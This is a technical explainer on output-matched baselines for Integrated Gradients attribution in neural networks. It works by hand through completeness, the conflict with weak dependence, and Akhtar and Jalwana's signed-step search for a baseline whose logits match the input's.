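# Output-matched baselines in neural network attribution

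## Attribution, baselines and what it means to match an output

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining how a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, arrives at its output on a particular input. They give each feature of that input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a field in a loan application, a score for how much it contributed to the output. Many of these methods need a second input, the baseline, and score each feature by comparing the two. Practitioners mostly choose the baseline for its appearance or origin, such as a black image, the average of the data, or random noise. In a smaller body of work, researchers choose it by the output the model gives for it. Some of these baselines give the same output as the explained input but differ from it in every feature. Others give an output that counts as neutral, such as equal probabilities for all classes. "Output-matched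 baseline" is a descriptive label for both kinds, not an established term.

### Why an attribution needs a baseline

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats the network as a function $F$ that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ into a single number. An attribution of $F(x)$ relative to a baseline $x'$ is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$. A classifier has one output per class, so the user has to choose which one to explain. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) notes that this is usually the output for the correct class.

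Attribution methods use a baseline because people assign blame by comparison, asking what would have happened without the cause. A network cannot run with a pixel missing, at least not without retraining, so some value has to replace it. Ancona and colleagues point out that any choice of baseline is ambiguous, because the replacement is itself a legal value of the feature and the network processes a missing pixel exactly as it would one that really has that value. Methods based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, also need a replacement. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) explains that these methods replace absent features with baseline values or average over a distribution of baselines.

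The gradient, the slope of the output in each feature at $x$, requires no baseline, but it can miss a feature's contribution because networks flatten out. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is the larger of $z$ and 0. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ would get no credit for the increase.

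Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Write $p_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x$ for the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along this line, and $\partial_i F$ for the slope of $F$ in feature $i$. Then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \partial_i F(p_\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average slope in feature $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. For the network above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole change in the output.

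That agreement is a general property called completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

To prove completeness, let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at the point $p_\alpha$. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over features of the slope times $(x_i - x_i')$. Integrating from 0 to 1 shows that $g(1) - g(0)$ equals the sum of the IG scores. The proof requires only technical differentiability conditions, so completeness holds for any baseline. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using completeness to check that there are enough points.

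### The scores change with the baseline

Ancona and colleagues use a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments: $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. If $x_1 = 100{,}000$ dollars and $x_2 = 1{,}000$ dollars, then $C = 115{,}000$ dollars. Because the slope of a linear model is the same everywhere, IG reduces to each input's weight times that input's difference from the baseline.

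With the baseline $(0, 0)$, the scores are $1.05 \times 100{,}000 = 105{,}000$ and $10 \times 1{,}000 = 10{,}000$, so the first investment dominates. (The paper prints 1,000 for the second score, evidently a slip, since only 10,000 gives the correct total.) If the baseline is instead an imagined typical customer who put in 96,000 and 200, the scores become $1.05 \times 4{,}000 = 4{,}200$ and $10 \times 800 = 8{,}000$, and the second investment leads. Both answers are correct. The zero baseline divides up the full 115,000, while the other divides up the 12,200 by which this person is ahead of the typical customer.

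When features interact, the dependence on the baseline is harder to understand. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. The baseline $(0, 0)$ gives each feature ½. The baseline $(1, 0)$ gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1, because only the second feature changes between the baseline and the input. They conclude that both answers are valid, each for its own comparison.

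### The usual baselines

For images, the common default is the black image, with every pixel at zero. A black pixel in the explained image has the same value in the baseline, so $x_i - x_i' = 0$ and its score is zero, however much the network relies on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this on a photograph of a killer whale, where the black parts of the animal receive no attribution. The article also gives a medical example, in which IG with an all-zero baseline would give no importance to a blood sugar level of 0, even though a patient with that level would be in mortal danger. The scores of very dark pixels are also reduced, because $x_i - x_i'$ is close to zero. A baseline of another colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. Zero scores are wrong when the black region is the object, though they are defensible when black marks something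 absent, since absent things should score zero.

The alternatives each bring a different assumption:

- The mean of the data may be a state that never occurs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises this for climate-like systems, where a model trained on realistic states then has to respond to an unrealistic one.
- Random noise leaves each pixel a small chance of landing close to the input's own value, and such pixels drop out of the map.
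- A blurred copy of the input favours fine detail, since a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes under blurring.
- The image farthest from the input, pixel by pixel, avoids zero differences altogether, but it carries a good deal of information about the original and so hardly stands for missing information.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average over many baselines from the data instead of picking one. Their method, Expected Gradients, is

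$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x_i')\, \partial_i F(p_\alpha) \right]$$

where $D$ is the data distribution and $p_\alpha$ is now a random point on the line from the sampled baseline to the input. A black pixel can now earn a score, because most of the sampled images are not black at that spot. The cost is slower convergence for the same number of samples. Averaging both sides of the completeness equation over $D$ also shows what the scores add up to: the output on $x$ minus the mean output over the data.

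Changing only the baseline can nearly double an attribution method's score. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) ran IG on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18 classifier and evaluated the maps with DiffID, on which higher scores are better. IG scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. *IG2* (2024) reports no consensus on which baseline is best.

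### An early condition on the output

When Sundararajan and colleagues introduced IG, they advised developers to check that the baseline $x'$ has a score near zero. Their reason was that if $F(x') \approx 0$, completeness makes the attributions add up to roughly $F(x)$, so one can read them as shares of the output without referring to the baseline. The all-zero input often meets this condition. In a network without additive biases, whose activation functions pass through the origin, a zero input gives exactly zero for every class, and Ancona and colleagues report that the output tends to stay near zero even with biases. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) introduces the baseline as an image on which the classifier's prediction is close to zero.

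The 2017 paper also describes the baseline as an input on which the prediction is neutral, which can differ from an input with a score near zero. With 1,000 classes, equal probabilities mean 0.001 for each class, so a neutral score is effectively a near-zero score. With two classes, equal probabilities mean 0.5 for each, and a score near zero means that the network confidently predicts the other class, which is about as far from neutral as a prediction can be.

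In the 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues also wanted the baseline to convey a complete absence of signal, because they did not consider the output sufficient. A tiny, carefully designed perturbation of an unrelated image can produce a zero score for the class in question, and the attributions may then reflect artefacts of that constructed image. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) expresses doubt that one fixed baseline can serve all inputs and still stay close to the data.

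### Two targets, and several things to match

Output matching turns the condition into a rule for selecting baselines. An input $x'$ qualifies only if $F(x')$ equals a fixed target output $t$ or is within a small tolerance of it. The proposals use different targets.

In an own-output match, $t$ is the model's output on the explained input, so the target changes with the input. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) defines its desired baseline this way and also requires every feature to differ from the input's by at least a fixed amount δ. In a neutral-output match, $t$ is an output considered uninformative, such as equal class probabilities or the mean prediction. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) looks for baselines on the decision boundary, where the competing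 classes score equally.

"The same output" is still ambiguous for a classifier. The last layer produces logits, the raw class scores, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the logits on the explained input are (2, 1, 0), the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A baseline with logits (2, 4, 0) matches the first logit exactly, but the probability of the first class is only about 0.12 and the network predicts the second class. A baseline with logits (5, 4, 3) matches every probability but none of the logits, because adding the same amount to all logits leaves the softmax unchanged. A baseline has to match all the logits to guarantee that everything computed from them matches too.

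*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) infers from this invariance that an individual logit is meaningless on its own, which is a reason to be wary of matching just one. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that attribution methods do not clearly distinguish between explaining logits and explaining probabilities. This distinction affects the scores for a matched baseline. In the example, the baseline matches the input's probabilities, but if IG explains the first logit, the scores sum to $2 - 5 = -3$.

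### Why so many inputs share an output

A level set is the set of all inputs for which a model gives the same output. In the investment model, the level set of 115,000 is the line $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2 = 115{,}000$. It contains the explained input and infinitely many other points, including (80,000, 3,100) and (60,000, 5,200).

The same counting works in higher dimensions. One equation removes one degree of freedom, so $n$ features leave $n - 1$. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) proves that, for a continuously differentiable function of $d$ variables, a level set on which the gradient never vanishes is a smooth surface of dimension $d - 1$. The lemma does not directly cover ReLU networks, because they have kinks. Away from the kinks, the count is the same wherever the gradient is non-zero, and where the gradient is zero, a whole region shares one output. A colour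 image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Even matching all 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier imposes only 1,000 equations, which generically leaves more than 149,000 degrees of freedom.

A level set can also be disconnected. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (2022) illustrates this with the Ackley function, a bumpy test surface on which four separate curves belong to one level set. An input and its matched baseline can therefore lie on separate pieces, with no path of constant output between them. The straight line that IG follows may pass through points with quite different outputs even when the outputs at its two ends match.

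### What a match does to the sum

Completeness settles the total before anyone has computed a gradient. With an exact own-output match $F(x) = F(x')$, and the scores sum to zero. With a neutral match they sum to $F(x)$ minus the neutral output. An approximate match leaves a remainder equal to the mismatch. All of this assumes that the matched quantity is also the one that IG explains. The investment model shows the pattern, if one takes 100,000 as the mean prediction and hence as neutral:

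| Baseline | Output on baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 105,000 | 10,000 | 115,000 |
| (80,000, 3,100), own-output match | 115,000 | 21,000 | −21,000 | 0 |
| (60,000, 5,200), own-output match | 115,000 | 42,000 | −42,000 | 0 |
| (80,000, 1,600), neutral match | 100,000 | 21,000 | −6,000 | 15,000 |
| (90,000, 550), neutral match | 100,000 | 10,500 | 4,500 | 15,000 |

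Matching fixes the last column but not how the total is divided between the features. Both scores are twice as large under one own-output match as under the other, and the second score has opposite signs under the two neutral matches. With the neutral matches, one can still read the scores as shares of the 15,000 dollars by which the prediction exceeds the average. With an own-output match, the scores sum to zero even though the model predicts 115,000 dollars, so there is no total to divide. A positive score for one feature then means only that changes in other features offset it.

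## The argument for matching the input's own output, tested by hand

Although matching the baseline's output to the input's own leaves no total to divide, Akhtar and Jalwana do it because of the slopes along the path. IG can rank two features one way for one input and the opposite way for another, even though the network applies the same weights to both inputs. This can happen when the path from the baseline runs through regions where the network applies different weights. Akhtar and Jalwana therefore want a baseline that keeps the path out of those regions, and they use equal outputs to find it.

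### Weak dependence and completeness

A network built from ReLU units is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into pieces, and within each piece the network is a single linear function with its own weights and constant term (the bias). The weights of a piece are the gradient at every point in it.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, pointed out that people want attributions to capture both a local idea, that a feature is important if changing it changes the output a lot, and a global one, that the scores should account for the output numerically. They made the local idea precise as weak dependence, which allows an attribution to depend on the input only through the linear piece in which the input lies. Two inputs in the same piece must get the same scores, as they do from the plain gradient. For the global idea they used a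 looser form of completeness than the sum rule for IG, requiring only that some formula gives $F(x) - F(x')$ from the two points and the scores at each.

They then proved, by counting parameters, that no attribution can satisfy both conditions for piecewise-linear functions in general. With $D$ features, a linear piece has $D$ weights and one bias, so it takes $D + 1$ numbers to describe, but an attribution has only $D$ scores. If the scores depend only on the piece, some different linear functions must share the same scores (leaving aside contrived encodings that pack two numbers into one). When $x$ and $x'$ lie in different pieces, the change in output depends on both biases, and the scores don't contain enough information to recover it.

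A function of one feature shows the conflict. Let its slope be 1 up to $x = 1$, then $k$ up to $x = 2$, and 3 after that. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 3$ the output rises by $1 + k + 3$. The gradient at the input is 3 whatever $k$ is, so nobody can recover the rise from the gradients at the two ends. IG gives $4 + k$, which is exactly the rise, but that score depends on a piece that contains neither the input nor the baseline. (This example is an original illustration, as are all the calculations below that carry no author's name. They are not results from the papers.)

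In the supplement to their paper, Srinivas and Fleuret note that the conflict disappears if the network has no biases, or if the input and the baseline lie in the same linear piece, where the biases cancel. They call these corner cases and do not build on them. Their remedy, full-gradients, supplies the missing numbers by scoring the biases inside the network as well as the input features. For the one-variable network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, it credits the whole output of 1 to a bias and nothing to the input. They consider it an advantage that the method needs no baseline.

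### An order that flips inside one piece

To show what goes wrong when IG keeps completeness and gives up weak dependence, Srinivas and Fleuret use this function:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 3x_2 & \text{if both features are at most } 1 \\ 3x_1 + x_2 & \text{if both features exceed } 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The straight line from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to the input $(1.5, 1.5)$ follows the diagonal and enters a different linear piece of the function at $(1, 1)$. The slopes for the first and second features are 1 and 3 over the first unit, then 3 and 1 over the remaining half unit. The first feature scores $1 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2.5$ and the second scores $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 = 3.5$. The scores sum to 6, which is the output.

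For the input $(4, 4)$, the line runs for three units in the upper piece. The scores are $1 + 9 = 10$ and $3 + 3 = 6$, so the first feature now scores higher. At $(2, 2)$ both features score 4. All three inputs lie in the piece where the first feature has three times the weight of the second, yet as the input moves up the diagonal, IG scores the second feature above the first, then equal to it, then below it.

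Akhtar and Jalwana give a version of this example with $x_1 + 4x_2 + 1$ in the lower piece and $4x_1 + x_2 + 2$ in the upper one. The zero-baseline scores printed in their preprint do not follow from that function. Calculated by hand, the scores are $(3, 4.5)$ for $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(13, 7)$ for $(4, 4)$. The order of the two scores still flips between these inputs, so the error does not affect their point. Their function also jumps from 6 to 7 at $(1, 1)$, so each pair of scores sums to one less than the change in output. Srinivas and Fleuret's function has no jump on the diagonal and is easier to work with.

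Whether the flip is a fault depends on the question. Along the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1.5, 1.5)$, the second feature contributed more of the output because its weight was 3 for most of the way, and IG's scores correctly reflect this. But for someone who wants to know which feature would now move the output most, the first feature matters three times as much. Srinivas and Fleuret regard both notions of importance as intuitive. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, call the zero-baseline scores misleading, because the relative importance in the upper piece is "clearly 3 to 1". The case for matched baselines depends on this second notion, since it assumes that IG should reproduce the weights at the input.

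### From a shared piece to a "desired baseline"

The exception that Srinivas and Fleuret set aside is the starting point for Akhtar and Jalwana. Their proposition is that a path attribution satisfies completeness and weak dependence together whenever the baseline and the input belong to the same linear piece. If the whole path lies in a piece with weights $w_i$, IG reduces to weight times difference, as it did for the linear investment model:

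$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = w_i\,(x_i - x_i')$$

These scores sum to the change in output, and they depend on the network only through the weights of the input's own piece. The path must stay inside that piece, but a straight path between two points in the same piece can leave it if the piece is, say, L-shaped. In a ReLU network, the straight path always stays inside if "piece" means the set of inputs that switch the same units on and off, because linear inequalities define that set and so make it convex.

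Nobody can easily list the linear pieces of a large vision model, so Akhtar and Jalwana need a condition they can compute. They call $x'$ a desired baseline for $x$ if

$$\lVert F(x) - F(x') \rVert_2 \approx 0 \quad \text{and} \quad |x_i - x_i'| \ge \delta \ \text{ for every feature } i$$

Here $F$ is the vector of logits, so the outputs must agree on every class, not only the predicted one. The output condition is meant to lead to a baseline at which the network uses similar weights, and the difference floor δ is meant to represent absence. Akhtar and Jalwana accept the older idea that a baseline stands for the absence of the input's features, but absence has no agreed definition for a pixel, so they use a minimum distance from the pixel's current value instead. The floor also rules out the trivial solution $x' = x$, which matches the output perfectly and gives every feature a score of zero.

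This definition makes the baseline specific to each input and model. *UNI* (2024) cites Akhtar and Jalwana's observation that the best baseline varies with the input, the model and the task.

### What happens to the ratio

Akhtar and Jalwana illustrate the shared-piece proposition with the baseline $(3, 3)$ in Srinivas and Fleuret's function. The input $(1.5, 1.5)$ gets the scores $3 \times (-1.5) = -4.5$ and $1 \times (-1.5) = -1.5$. Both are negative because the baseline has the higher output, but their ratio is the desired 3 to 1. With the same baseline, the input $(4, 4)$ gets the scores $(3, 1)$.

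However, the output is 12 on $(3, 3)$ and 6 on $(1.5, 1.5)$, so the baseline that restores the ratio does not match the input's output and would fail the definition of a desired baseline. The same is true in Akhtar and Jalwana's own version of the function, where the outputs are 17 and 9.5.

The baselines that match the output of $(1.5, 1.5)$ lie on the line $3x_1 + x_2 = 6$, and infinitely many of them are inside the upper piece. The table compares two of these with unmatched baselines for the same input.

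| Baseline | Output on baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| (3, 3) | 12 | −4.5 | −1.5 | −6 |
| (2, 3) | 9 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| (1.2, 2.4), own-output match | 6 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| (1.6, 1.2), own-output match | 6 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The ratio of 3 to 1 appears only for $(3, 3)$. Akhtar and Jalwana state that any baseline in the piece gives the ratio of the weights, but $(2, 3)$ is in the piece and gives two equal scores. A score is a weight multiplied by a difference, so the scores have the same ratio as the weights only if the baseline differs from the input by the same amount in both features, as their $(3, 3)$ happens to do.

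A matched baseline cannot preserve the ratio in this example. The scores must sum to zero, so the two features always get equal and opposite scores, whatever their weights are. Which feature gets the positive score depends on which side of the input the baseline lies. With the baseline $(1.2, 2.4)$, the first feature's score is positive and the second's is negative, and with $(1.6, 1.2)$ the signs are reversed. Averaging the scores uniformly over every matched baseline in the upper piece gives $(0.5, -0.5)$, which doesn't preserve the ratio either.

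With more than two features, the scores need not come in equal and opposite pairs, but each is still a weight times the difference between the input and the baseline. The definition sets a minimum size for that difference but doesn't otherwise fix its size or direction. Two people who find different matched baselines for the same image can therefore report opposite signs for the same pixel, even if neither has made a mistake.

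The definition can also have no solution. Both features exceed 1 in the upper piece, so a matched baseline for $(1.5, 1.5)$ can only lower the first feature by less than 0.5 or raise it by less than one sixth, the point at which the second feature drops to 1. No other piece produces the output 6. If δ is 0.5 or more, this input therefore has no desired baseline. If δ is between one sixth and 0.5, only baselines with a lower first feature remain, so the choice of δ determines the signs of the scores.

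These calculations also show a gap in the proposition itself. Srinivas and Fleuret's weak dependence requires the same scores for every input in a piece. With the baseline fixed at $(3, 3)$, the inputs $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(4, 4)$ get different scores, $(-4.5, -1.5)$ and $(3, 1)$. The slopes depend only on the piece, but the scores also depend on $x - x'$, the difference between the input and the baseline. Yang and colleagues prove a similar lemma and handle this by ignoring that difference. In their example, a nearby reference gives both inputs the scores $\epsilon(3, 1)$, where $\epsilon$ is a scaling factor. This again assumes that both features differ from the reference by the same amount.

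Moving the baseline with the input, so that their difference stays constant, repairs the proposition. For instance, every baseline could be 0.3 lower than its input in the first feature and 0.9 higher in the second. As long as the baseline stays in the upper piece, its output matches the input's, and every input gets the scores $(0.9, -0.9)$. Completeness and weak dependence now both hold exactly, but the scores still don't reflect the ratio of 3 to 1, so the two properties together do not provide what the example was supposed to restore.

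### Equal outputs in different pieces

The matched baselines so far have all been in the same linear piece as the input, but the output condition does not guarantee even that. Let $F = |x_1| + x_2$, which has weights $(1, 1)$ for positive $x_1$ and $(-1, 1)$ for negative $x_1$. The input $(2, 1)$ and the baseline $(-1, 2)$ are in different pieces, but both give 3, and they differ by at least 1 in each feature.

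On the line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ goes from −1 to 2. The output's slope with respect to $x_1$ is −1 for the first third of the line and 1 for the rest, which averages to one third. The first feature changes by 3, so it scores 1. The slope for the second feature is 1 throughout, and that feature changes by −1, so it scores −1. IG therefore gives $(1, -1)$, while multiplying the weights of the input's own piece by the same differences would give $(3, -1)$. The first feature loses two thirds of its score because part of the path lies in the other piece, which is what the shared-piece argument was meant to prevent.

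Completeness does not reveal the error, because the IG scores sum to zero, as they should when the baseline's output matches the input's. The pair $(3, -1)$ fails completeness, with a sum of 2, because it is computed as if the input's piece extended all the way to the baseline.

The two halves of the definition are also in tension. A baseline close enough to the input almost always lies in the same piece and, by continuity, has nearly the same output, but the difference floor rules out these baselines. A larger δ makes the baseline a better stand-in for absence but, other things being equal, also makes the path more likely to cross into another piece.

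### Flat gradients return

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients (IG) to capture what a flat gradient misses. Akhtar and Jalwana endorse that purpose and add that the result is non-local, meaning it includes gradients from points away from the input, only if the baseline actually encodes absence.

The gradient is constant within one linear piece, so the formula $w_i(x_i - x_i')$ contains only the gradient at the input. A feature with a gradient of zero therefore scores zero, however far away the baseline is. The difference floor doesn't change this, because it can only enlarge scores that are already non-zero.

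Yang and colleagues hope to overcome this by averaging over many nearby references whose pixel values differ considerably from the input's. If all the references share the input's piece, a feature's average attribution is still its weight times the average difference, so a feature with zero weight still gets zero. Averaging can recover such a feature only if some references lie outside the piece, and the lemma about shared pieces doesn't apply to those references.

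The aims conflict even in an example with two features. Let $F = \min(x_1, 1) + x_2$, so that the first feature stops mattering once it reaches 1, and take the input $(2, 1)$, with output 2. From the zero baseline, IG gives $(1, 1)$, which credits the first feature with the rise it caused. The gradient at the input is $(0, 1)$. Any baseline in the input's own piece gives the first feature zero. If that baseline also matches the output exactly, it must have $x_2 = 1$, the same as the input, which violates the difference floor.

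To satisfy the whole definition, the baseline has to lie outside the input's piece. One possibility is $(0.5, 1.5)$, which has output 2 and differs from the input by 1.5 and 0.5. Its scores are $(0.5, -0.5)$, so the first feature gets some credit again. This baseline protects against a flat gradient only because it lies outside that piece. The weak-dependence argument for output matching and the old argument for integrating over a path cannot both apply to the same feature of the same input.

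Long paths also have drawbacks. *Self Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (2026) argues that path methods often accumulate noisy gradients from saturated regions, where the output has flattened. This is a reason to choose the path carefully, but not to prefer one that stays in the input's piece, because if that piece is flat, the whole path is saturated.

A matched baseline recovers the weights in one case: when it shares the input's piece and every feature differs by exactly δ, some upward and some downward. Each score is then $+\delta w_i$ or $-\delta w_i$. For example, if $F = 3x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3$ and the baseline lowers the first feature by δ and raises the other two by δ, the output changes by $-3\delta + \delta + 2\delta = 0$. The baseline therefore matches, and the scores are $(3\delta, -\delta, -2\delta)$. Reversing all three changes also gives a match and reverses the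 sign of every score. The absolute values are $\delta\,(3, 1, 2)$ both times.

As Srinivas and Fleuret note, saliency displays often discard the signs and rescale what remains. The map from this matched baseline is then identical to a map of the absolute gradient, which takes one gradient calculation and no baseline. If the differences are unequal, the map also reflects how far each feature moved, and that information comes from the search for the baseline, not from the network.

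### Do similar logits mean similar weights?

Akhtar and Jalwana use "≈ 0" in their definition and defend it by arguing that similar outputs encourage the baseline to use similar model weights. This is weaker than claiming that equal outputs guarantee a shared piece. Counterexamples with one output do not settle it, because an image classifier has many logits and a desired baseline has to match all of them.

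But matching more logits is not enough by itself. Consider a network with two logits, $|x_1| + x_2$ and $|x_1| + x_3$. Both logits are 3 on the input $(2, 1, 1)$ and on the baseline $(-1, 2, 2)$, although every feature differs by at least 1. For both logits, the weight of the first feature is 1 at the input and −1 at the baseline. An ImageNet classifier still has far more pixel values than logits, so this can happen in many more ways than in this three-feature example.

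A trained network might still behave better than the worst case. Its final logits are combinations of the activity of its last hidden layer, so two images that produce nearly the same logits may well activate many of the same units. Yang and colleagues depend on a similar assumption. They acknowledge that it is hard to identify which inputs share a linear piece, so they approximate the pieces by clustering the training images by their logits, on the grounds that the model behaves largely alike within a cluster. That assumption is plausible for real photographs, but less clearly so for a baseline that an optimiser constructs to match a set of logits, as in Akhtar and Jalwana's search, because the output condition does not require the baseline to produce those logits in the same way as the photograph.

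Some evidence counts against this claim. *UNI* describes attacks in which imperceptible noise dramatically changes an image's attribution map but not its predicted class. These attacks do not necessarily preserve every logit, so they do not directly refute the claim. But they do show that the quantities used to compute an attribution can change greatly between two almost identical images that the network classifies alike, and a desired baseline is by design much further from its input than these images are from each other.

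The claim can be tested directly. For each input and its matched baseline, one can record which ReLU units are active at each point, or compare the two gradients, and check whether they agree more than they do for unmatched baselines at the same distance. The distance must be held constant because nearby points tend to share weights whether or not their outputs have been matched. In a network with millions of units, the two points probably won't share exactly the same linear piece, since switching a single unit on or off can create a new one, so the useful measure would be how similar the gradients are along the path. Strong agreement would support Akhtar and Jalwana's reply, but it would also mean that their scores are close to gradient times difference and miss flattened features, as the gradient does.

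## Akhtar and Jalwana's search for a matched baseline

In an example with two features, an equation gives the matched baseline, but an image classifier has no such equation, so Akhtar and Jalwana search for the baseline by optimisation. They start from a blurred copy of the image and adjust its pixels until the network's logits come close to those for the original. They then compute scores from this baseline with a modified form of IG that leaves out some of the gradients along the path.

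### The search line by line

The search takes the image $x$, the network $F$, the difference floor δ and a tolerance ε for the logits. It runs as follows:

1. Blur $x$ with a Gaussian filter and use the result as the first candidate $x'$.
2. Stop if the distance between the logits, $\lVert F(x) - F(x') \rVert_2$, is below ε.
3. Otherwise, move every pixel of $x'$ up or down by a small fixed amount. The direction is the sign of a gradient, chosen so that the logit distance shrinks.
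4. If a pixel is now within δ of its original value, push it further away on the side where it already lies.
5. Clip all pixels to the valid range and return to line 2.

A two-pixel image is small enough to work through the search by hand. Let $F = 3x_1 + x_2$, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and take the input $(0.6, 0.2)$, whose output is 2. Suppose the blur moves each pixel three eighths of the way towards the other, which gives $(0.45, 0.35)$. Let the step be 0.05, δ be 0.1 and ε be 0.02, and suppose line 4 places a pixel exactly δ from its original value.

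| Round | After the signed step | After the floor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.45, 0.35) | 1.70 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.40) | (0.50, 0.40) | 1.90 |
| 2 | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.50, 0.45) | 1.95 |
| 3 | (0.55, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 2.00 |

The output is too low throughout, so each step raises both pixels. From the second round on, the floor returns the first pixel to 0.50 each time, so the remaining increase in output comes only from the second pixel. The search ends at a uniform grey, $(0.5, 0.5)$. IG then gives $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ for the first pixel and $1 \times (-0.3) = -0.3$ for the second.

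A search that starts on the other side of the input fails to find a match. From $(0.75, 0.05)$, with output 2.30, the first round leads to $(0.70, 0)$, with output 2.10. The next step lowers both pixels, but the floor returns the first to 0.70 and clipping returns the second to 0, so the candidate never moves again. No baseline on that side can match, because a first pixel of 0.70 or more contributes at least 2.1 to the output. An implementation therefore needs a cap on the number of rounds, and a candidate that reaches the cap may not match the output.

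### Why a signed step reduces the mismatch

Let $J(x')$ measure the mismatch, for instance as half the squared logit distance, and let η be the step size. The update in line 3 then has the form

$$x' \leftarrow x' - \eta\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla J(x')\big)$$

where sgn is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. Akhtar and Jalwana support the step with a lemma. That such a step lowers the mismatch follows from a first-order approximation. A small change $d$ in the candidate gives

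$$J(x' + d) \approx J(x') + \sum_i d_i\, \partial_i J(x')$$

If no pixel may change by more than η, the sum is lowest when every pixel changes by the full η in the direction opposite to the sign of its slope. The mismatch then falls by about $\eta \sum_i |\partial_i J(x')|$.

Attackers use the same update to fool classifiers. In a targeted adversarial attack, the attacker alters an image slightly so that the network assigns it a class the attacker chooses. *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2019) gives the formula for one standard attack, the Basic Iterative Method, which subtracts a small multiple of the sign of the loss gradient in each round. Akhtar and Jalwana instead target the logits that the network already gives for the original image. They also start away from that image and keep a minimum distance from it, whereas an attacker starts at the image and tries to stay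 close.

The step can have a large effect on the logits because small changes add up over many pixels. If a logit has an average slope of 0.001 in each of the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, a coordinated step of 0.01 in every value changes that logit by about 1.5. A search can therefore reach the required logits without making the candidate look much more like the original.

The step's power also makes it coarse. In the two-pixel example, a step of 0.05 in both pixels always changes the output by 0.2. Without the floor, the output would go from 1.70 to 1.90 to 2.10 and back to 1.90, never coming closer than 0.10 to the target. The search could meet the tolerance of 0.02 only because the floor happened to hold one pixel still. A smaller step, or one that shrinks as the search proceeds, avoids this oscillation. The approximation is also local, so at a candidate where the gradient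 of $J$ is zero, the step does nothing even if the logits are still far apart.

*Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* also compares attributions for clean images with attributions for their adversarial versions. The scores are distributed differently, and in the example shown, the clean image's scores are larger. This suggests that images made by signed steps can have unusual gradients, which bears on Akhtar and Jalwana's hope that similar outputs come with similar weights. The evidence is only indirect, because an adversarial image is designed to have a different prediction from its original.

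### Where the floor fails

Clipping in line 5 can undo the minimum difference enforced in line 4. Suppose a pixel's original value is 0.95, the candidate's value after the signed step is 0.97, and δ is 0.1. Line 4 pushes the candidate's value above 1, and line 5 clips it back to 1. The difference is then 0.05, half of what the definition requires.

A fully white pixel can end up with the same value in the baseline as in the input, so it scores zero, as black pixels do with a black baseline. In the middle of a white area, blurring changes nothing, so the candidate also starts at 1. If the signed step raises it, the floor raises it further, and clipping returns it to exactly 1. A later round can lower it only if the gradient changes sign. Black pixels can get stuck in the same way at the other end of the range.

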